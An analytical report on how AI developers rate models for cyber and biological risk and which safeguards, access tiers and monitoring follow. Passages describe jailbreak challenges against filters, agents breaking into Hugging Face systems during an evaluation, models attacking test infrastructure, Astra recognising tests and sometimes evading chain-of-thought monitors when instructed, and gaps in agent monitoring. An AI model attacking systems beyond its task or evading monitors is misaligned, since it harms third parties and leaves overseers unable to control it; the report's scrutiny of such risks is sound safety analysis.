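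OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It reported that Astra's success rate was "much higher" than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra needed far less output. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart but does not state them in its text, so others have no number to quote or compare for the most relevant benchmark result. During these tests, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is closer to the definition of Critical than anything in the original benchmark.

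In another internal test, OpenAI gave the models 22 challenges in software similar to what it uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

The strongest evidence comes from the expert-led assessments. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory setting. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to share expertise or steer the research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

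OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and attack details because the flaws might still be unfixed. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but it doesn't explain other omissions. OpenAI did not say how many targets Astra had tried, how often it had failed, or which of the two conditions for Critical it had met, though the plain-language summary follows the condition about unknown flaws. OpenAI also did not date the individual tests, so outsiders can't tell which results led it to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets". The outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the rating may depend on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened.

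The rating seems reasonable on this evidence. OpenAI also had less reason to exaggerate a finding that delayed its product than one that would have sped it up, although a reputation for exceptional hacking ability may help it sell cyber-defence services.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such public trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

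Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, had access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of about 1.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but its results were also compatible with AI being a fairly large benefit or a large disadvantage.

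Other results leaned towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

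The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two of the funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by leading AI companies. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

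Models from mid-2025 did well on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial's results make an average benefit much larger than 2.6-fold unlikely for novices like these, which is a reason not to infer a large effect from benchmark scores alone.

The null result from 2025 is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of the participants' difficulties came from model errors, such as wrong genetic sequences and unsuitable reagents, which newer models may make less often. Others came from physical tasks, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. These are hard to learn from text, so a better chatbot might not help much. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that uplift rises as fast as test scores, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how far uplift has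 risen since.

The trial also measured the average performance of volunteers who had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. But a real attempt would also be harder, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

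Participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models. Anthropic had released it a month earlier under ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that tier. The trial doesn't show that the model was below the tier, because the intervals around its results include effects that many people would call significant help, and Anthropic's definition gives no number for "significant".

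### Claude Opus 5.5 and the lower biological threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model in CB-1, the lower of the company's two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. The higher tier, CB-2, is for novel weapons. Anthropic says it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, wording that leaves open whether the model actually has them.

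On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models it has "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier the same month, where it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the lower threshold. Opus 5.5 is therefore in CB-1 because its predecessors were placed there as a precaution. Anthropic has not established that any of these models would enable a novice to make a weapon.

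For the lower tier, this is a cautious way to proceed. If the original precaution was unnecessary, each new model inherits safeguards it doesn't need, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The same reasoning is riskier for the higher tier, where a new model inherits a finding that the threshold has not been crossed. A series of modest gains can carry a model over the threshold even if no single gain looks large enough. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had earlier found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5, which was already a close call.

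Anthropic's main protection against this is expert red-teaming, in which specialists work with the model and look for its limits. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field missed. Anthropic had seen such weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 and judged that they ruled out CB-2. It concluded that Opus 5.5 still could not replace a scarce human expert. METR (2026) also tested the model before release, but only for its effect on AI research, and did not set out to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds.

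Developers can infer a smaller model's tier from that of a larger one. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 must be below the higher threshold if Opus 5.5 is, because Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. This inference is usually safe, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular task. Haiku 5.5, a small model, did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. Anthropic was not worried, partly because Haiku 5.5 then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

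### When models reach the top score

A benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. A perfect score shows only that a model's ability is at least as high as the hardest question requires, so a model just above that level and one far beyond it score the same. Since Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning setting, a much stronger successor would get the same result. Developers also can no longer use the test to rule out a tier, because that depended on models failing it.

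Models can saturate these tests quickly. On capture-the-flag challenges, a common kind of hacking exercise, OpenAI's scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and a second test it had used to assess High cyber capability, because models had saturated them. For the same reason, it was considering retiring two of the four tests behind Astra's High rating in biology.

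Developers can write harder tests, and OpenAI's new biology tests use unpublished experimental data partly to prevent contamination. But harder tests take time and outside collaborators, and someone still has to decide what score would be worrying. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic introduced in May. It found that Anthropic's determination depended mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts.

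According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 version of the company's policy puts less emphasis on tests that rule a threshold in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This involves judgement calls, according to the summary, because the model saturates many of the concrete tests.

A specialist can notice that a model shows only a superficial grasp of a paper it cites, which a multiple-choice score would not reveal. But outsiders cannot repeat an expert's judgement the way they can rerun a public benchmark. That judgement may also depend on which experts the company asked, how long they had and how hard they tried.

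The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 protections, but wrote that the process behind the decision "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Putting one model in the right tier doesn't show that the same method will work for the next.

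## Restrictions that follow from a chemical or biological tier

When a model reaches the first chemical or biological tier, most people can still use it, but automated filters check their requests and the model's answers, and some requests go unanswered. The company also has to vet researchers who need fewer restrictions, look for people who have bypassed the filters, and protect the model's weights from theft.

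Anthropic has published the most detail about such measures. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its current policy still requires at least these protections for a model that could help people with basic training make a known weapon.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that making a weapon takes a long time, requires skill and often fails, so a novice would probably need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main concern is therefore "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards. The company does not aim to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

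The filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are language models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that divides requests into those it prohibits, those it clearly permits, and those that may be acceptable but are close to prohibited ones. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the filters on them.

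At first the filters covered only biological weapons, although the tier also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that even within biology, the company was not trying to block every misuse involving weapons that might kill people without causing a pandemic.

Some legitimate researchers need answers that the filters block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation it already works with, after checking that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. The exemption applies only to certain filters. Anthropic still monitors the account and can turn the filters back on.

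Anthropic also looks for attacks that the filters miss. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations after the answers have been sent, which can reveal new jailbreaks. A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many variations and retrain the filters on them, often within ten days.

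This monitoring has found attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases in the report involved only Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who needs access must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing a theft.

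The security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, although they are best placed to steal them. Anthropic broadened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The two-person rule still makes theft harder for everyone, including the excluded employees.

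### Evidence that the filters work

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which outsiders made many of the attacks. In an early study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unfiltered model would give.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge in which 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four spent about 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33. The jailbroken answers were usually less detailed than an unfiltered model's, though this was probably in large part because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

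These results are reassuring about casual misuse but less so about skilled attackers, for whom 50 hours is little more than a week's work. One person who publishes a jailbreak can also save everyone else the effort. The challenge used questions about chemical weapons, and its filters differed from those Anthropic later deployed. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed filters might be less robust because they are smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests.

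Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran automated tests on a near-final version of the filters. A test item counted as blocked if the filters stopped either the question or the model's answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
| --- | --- |
| WMDP, public questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory troubleshooting | 72.3% |
| Prompts from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
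| 10,000 altered versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are less worrying than they look, because the public question sets leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not expect to block every question in them. The two figures listed last measure resistance to attacks Anthropic already knew about, so they are weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

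Anthropic has published less about how often the filters block harmless requests. In an experiment on retraining the filters against new jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most users rarely ask such questions, and Anthropic expected false positives to affect only a narrow range of ordinary traffic. But a working biologist would find it a serious nuisance to have about one question in five blocked.

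Anthropic expects the filters to fail some of the time. It predicted that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on one day in five to ten, or less often, which is up to 73 days a year. The spacing of those days matters, since a novice who needs months of help gains less from scattered days than from one long stretch. Anthropic is less sure about an attacker who quickly gets a good plan from the model and then carries it out without further help.

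For newer models, the published evidence is mostly about cyberattacks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber filters in over 1,000 hours. That result provides little evidence about the biology filters on the same model.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker assumed in the lower tier.

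Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 that were not, along with a random sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That makes serious harm unlikely, although the search relied on one model to spot it. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar gaps that it did not know about. The tests in the table could not have revealed this gap because they measured how well the filters work when they are running.

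### Broader filters on Fable 5

In 2025 Anthropic blocked a narrow set of biology requests. A year later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a filter detected a request about biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told.

Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced attackers as well as novices, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task.

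The filters on Fable 5, including those for cyber requests, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected users unevenly. The biology filter would have left a biologist with little use for the model, though a programmer might never notice it.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If these results hold, the large majority of the original fallbacks were on requests the company now considers safe to answer. Most of the newly allowed requests concern everyday health, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic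 says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic released its next model in September in two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and researchers who need direct access must apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which admits only vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company has been working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. Other researchers in biology and chemistry are limited to its Opus models.

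Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. This includes traffic from business customers and traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. Anthropic has promised not to train new models on this data.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI first treated a product as High for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has the same rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at this tier needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. The framework does not require the misuse safeguards for internal use, so employees could have access to a less restricted version than the public one.

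OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. It also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can get in the way of useful research. Selected institutions can use a less restricted version of OpenAI's services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. They must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls.

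Google requires a written argument for release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a "safety case review" before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. The review includes a detailed analysis of how Google has reduced the risks to "manageable levels". Google can therefore choose safeguards that suit the product, but outsiders have less to check than they do with Anthropic's list.

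In its 2025 framework, Google recommended weight security for its CBRN level roughly in line with SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels. This is modest for a model that could add to severe harm, and well below what Anthropic recommends for its next tier.

### What the next tier adds

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of requests. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

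The recommendation to the industry is far more demanding. Under it, a developer should make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hacking groups.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and a model that reached it would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. The company now promises less and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to put strong protections in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence.

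This argument has some merit, because strong security at Anthropic would do little good if a state could steal an equally capable model from a competitor. But it depends on a competitor having such a model. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities that were not available anywhere else. While that was true, theft of Anthropic's weights would have added a lot of risk, whatever its competitors were doing.

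Anthropic's original reason for leaving state hackers out of the ASL-3 security standard has also weakened. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that a model at this tier would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. In an August 2026 post, it warned that frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes. Broader filters do not reduce the risk from stolen weights. Anthropic's security may now be better than the 2025 standard, but the company has promised in its policy only that it will be no worse.

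Anthropic has made a firmer promise for when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model. In that case, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it defines "highly capable" by the automation of AI research, so a model that passed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger this commitment.

For users, formally crossing the novel-weapons threshold might change very little, because Anthropic already applies expanded filters to its Mythos-class models.

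Under OpenAI's policy, the next tier, Critical, would have a much larger effect, because reaching it is supposed to halt development. Astra did not reach Critical in biology, so the rule is untested there.

### Withheld models and published weights

So far, companies have responded to these tiers by releasing models generally with filters, as with Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, Fable 5 and Astra. None of the three companies appears to have withheld a model altogether on biological grounds. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad biology filters rather than wait for more precise ones, which it estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The only thing Anthropic has withheld from the public because of biological risk is the configuration with looser biology safeguards.

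Developers that publish a model's weights cannot rely on filters, because users can run their own copies without them. The version of the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic applied in 2025 required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The standard does not explicitly ban publishing weights, but it comes close in practice, because Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass if its weights were released.

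The security requirements also weigh against open release, since it would make little sense for a company to guard a model's weights against theft and then publish them. OpenAI requires such protection at High, so its framework leaves room for open release mainly below that tier. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as it could and judged that even this copy did not reach High. This test is more relevant than measuring how often the original model refuses harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do similar training.

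These rules bind only the companies that adopt them. If another developer published a model that gave novices the same help, the filters on Claude and ChatGPT would still stop people from misusing those two services, but an attacker could download the other model.

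## Restrictions that follow from a cyber tier

Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a biological virus spread more easily, so a company can block most such questions without upsetting many customers. Hacking is harder to restrict because the people who protect software do much the same work as the people who attack it. Both look for flaws, and a defender who finds one often writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to show that it is serious enough to fix quickly.

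The wording of a request rarely shows whether a user is defending a system or attacking it. OpenAI's example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. To tell them apart, a company has to know who the user is and whether they have permission to test the system. Cyber restrictions therefore work mostly by giving everyone a version of the model with strict safeguards and giving people who pass a check a looser one. SiliconANGLE (2026) described this as a shift among AI developers away from "blanket capability restrictions" and towards controls based on identity.

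### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The rating was a precaution, because OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March and was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to ai-productivity.pages.dev's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. GPT-5.6 Sol was at least the third High model, although some later accounts call it the first.

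OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Because it expected these measures to affect some legitimate security work, it started a pilot on release day called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave vetted users access with fewer restrictions. Researchers who needed more permissive access could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also expected many models with strong cyber skills to become widely available soon, including some with published weights. If so, restrictions can give defenders a head start by keeping these skills from attackers, but only for a short time.

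According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, the programme had three levels with GPT-5.5. Most people used the ordinary model. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks on a company's own systems.

OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described two levels of trusted access. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cyber requests, though the model could still refuse on its own. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less often.

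OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

OpenAI rated both models High, so a reader can learn very little from the tier about how much help a particular customer can get. Anyone who sees "High" on a system card also needs to find out which version of the model each group of customers can use. OpenAI does count vetting among its safeguards, and its leaders have to find the safeguards sufficient before a release. The Next Web therefore slightly overstated the problem when it argued that the framework governs capability but "does not govern who gets the keys".

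The levels have changed again since August. OpenAI's current help page lists these:

| Access level | Who can get it | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary users | General-purpose models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger verification | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
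| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this one model | GPT-6 Cyber |

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account and use its access. An organisation may have to describe its security work and the tasks it has in mind. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a broad criterion that gives it a lot of discretion. It says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. That partly addresses the concern about OpenAI's commercial interest in these decisions, but the page doesn't explain how the company weighs its criteria.

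Identity checks can't establish what customers will do once approved, so OpenAI keeps monitoring them and requires them to agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. The looser settings are also off by default, which limits accidents.

### Astra's restrictions

On 3 September, two days after rating Astra Critical, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after OpenAI first warned that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's August posts gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

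The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model both while OpenAI is developing it and at release. The table lists the main safeguards for Astra.

| During development | At release |
| --- | --- |
| A pause on internal work that did not meet the new security rules | A staggered launch that started with Daybreak organisations |
| Isolated computers and networks for running the model | Refusals and automated filters for all users |
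| Encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, the saved copies of the model | Broader refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk |
| Monitoring of all use of the model with tools | Monitoring of agents, with the power to pause or end many tasks |
| Alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use | Advanced cyber work for a few testers at first |

OpenAI's conditions included alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It included them because it was worried that an attacker could misuse Astra, or that Astra could take a harmful action nobody had asked for. Staff can cause such an action without meaning to, so restricting customers would not be enough. OpenAI also limited Astra's internal use for an initial period before letting more employees use it as a coding agent.

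OpenAI planned its safeguards against customer misuse around three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. The system card describes several layers of safeguards. Astra itself refuses many requests. A fast classifier sends conversations about cybersecurity to a slower model, which checks the answers against OpenAI's rules and can block them. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's internal patterns as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check is complete.

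OpenAI can also make Astra more cautious for particular accounts. Under the stricter setting, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it normally answers. Monitoring also covers more of these users' activity, since someone could split an attack into steps that each seem harmless.

The monitoring of Astra's own behaviour has some gaps. It runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent can take a harmful action before the monitoring system can stop it. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can raise an alert but cannot stop the conversation, because it cannot link the separate steps.

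OpenAI's plan for advanced cyber work also changed after launch, or at least ran late. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get access first and that Daybreak Blue would follow. More than two months after launch, its help page still listed standard safeguards for Astra under Daybreak Blue, and only Daybreak Red customers could get fewer refusals. The same was true of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says on the page that it is working on extending the looser settings to Blue, and recommends GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

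OpenAI rates Astra Critical, but on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that is tuned for security work and better at hacking, to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. It rates this model Critical too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities that it had reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research setup. The safety of such a model depends less on refusals and much more on whether OpenAI chose its customers well and can spot when they misuse it.

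### The Hugging Face incident and controls on testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

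A release gate does little to prevent this kind of accident. Because testers work with refusals and filters off, the tests for a tier are some of the riskiest work a developer does. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less so about evaluations, where those safeguards may be off.

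OpenAI first responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case. Its August post on the pace of development set out new requirements for what could resume. Model-written code must run in a more strongly isolated environment. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in models that continually attack these boundaries in simulations, to find weaknesses first. The strictest rules apply to Astra, specialised cyber models and all other cyber-related work.

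OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement covers models at the High tier, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new approach goes beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

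The monitoring starts with small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. A capable agent might do a lot of damage in an hour, so the monitoring is not a substitute for isolation. It also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

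OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a big improvement on the particular behaviour that caused the incident. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

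Astra may behave well because it recognises a test, which is one reason for caution. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it would hide anything on its own initiative. But it does weaken the case for relying on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has made monitoring a central part of its safeguards.

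OpenAI's new rules apply less firmly to outside testers. In its 7 August post, the company promised to give them "recommended security controls" for higher-risk evaluations. A tester with weaker isolation than OpenAI's could have the same kind of accident.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, so 8.5% of the attacks got past its refusals. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts and each has that chance of success, whatever happened to the others. The probability that at least one succeeds is

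1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. (GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate was also 59%, but that is a coincidence.) The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives more than 99%. The test sample adds some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which corresponds to a ten-attempt success rate of between 71% and 44%.

This calculation is crude because one person's attempts are not independent. If 8.5% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, someone who sent the same prompt ten times would have an 8.5% chance of success. But an attacker who learned from each refusal might do much better than 59%.

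The test prompts were harder than ordinary traffic because OpenAI had other models write them specifically to get past the safety training of GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra may have resisted the other half more easily. A prompt counted as successful if Astra gave some unsafe help, which is far short of a completed cyberattack.

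One of OpenAI's tests more closely resembles what an attacker would do. An automated attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models, but gave the rates only in a chart.

If the filters, as a second layer, independently caught 90% of the attacks that got past Astra's refusals, the chance of success would fall to 0.85% per attempt and about 8% over ten attempts. The 90% figure is illustrative, and the two layers may fail on the same attacks, since a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past Astra's refusals might also get past a filter.

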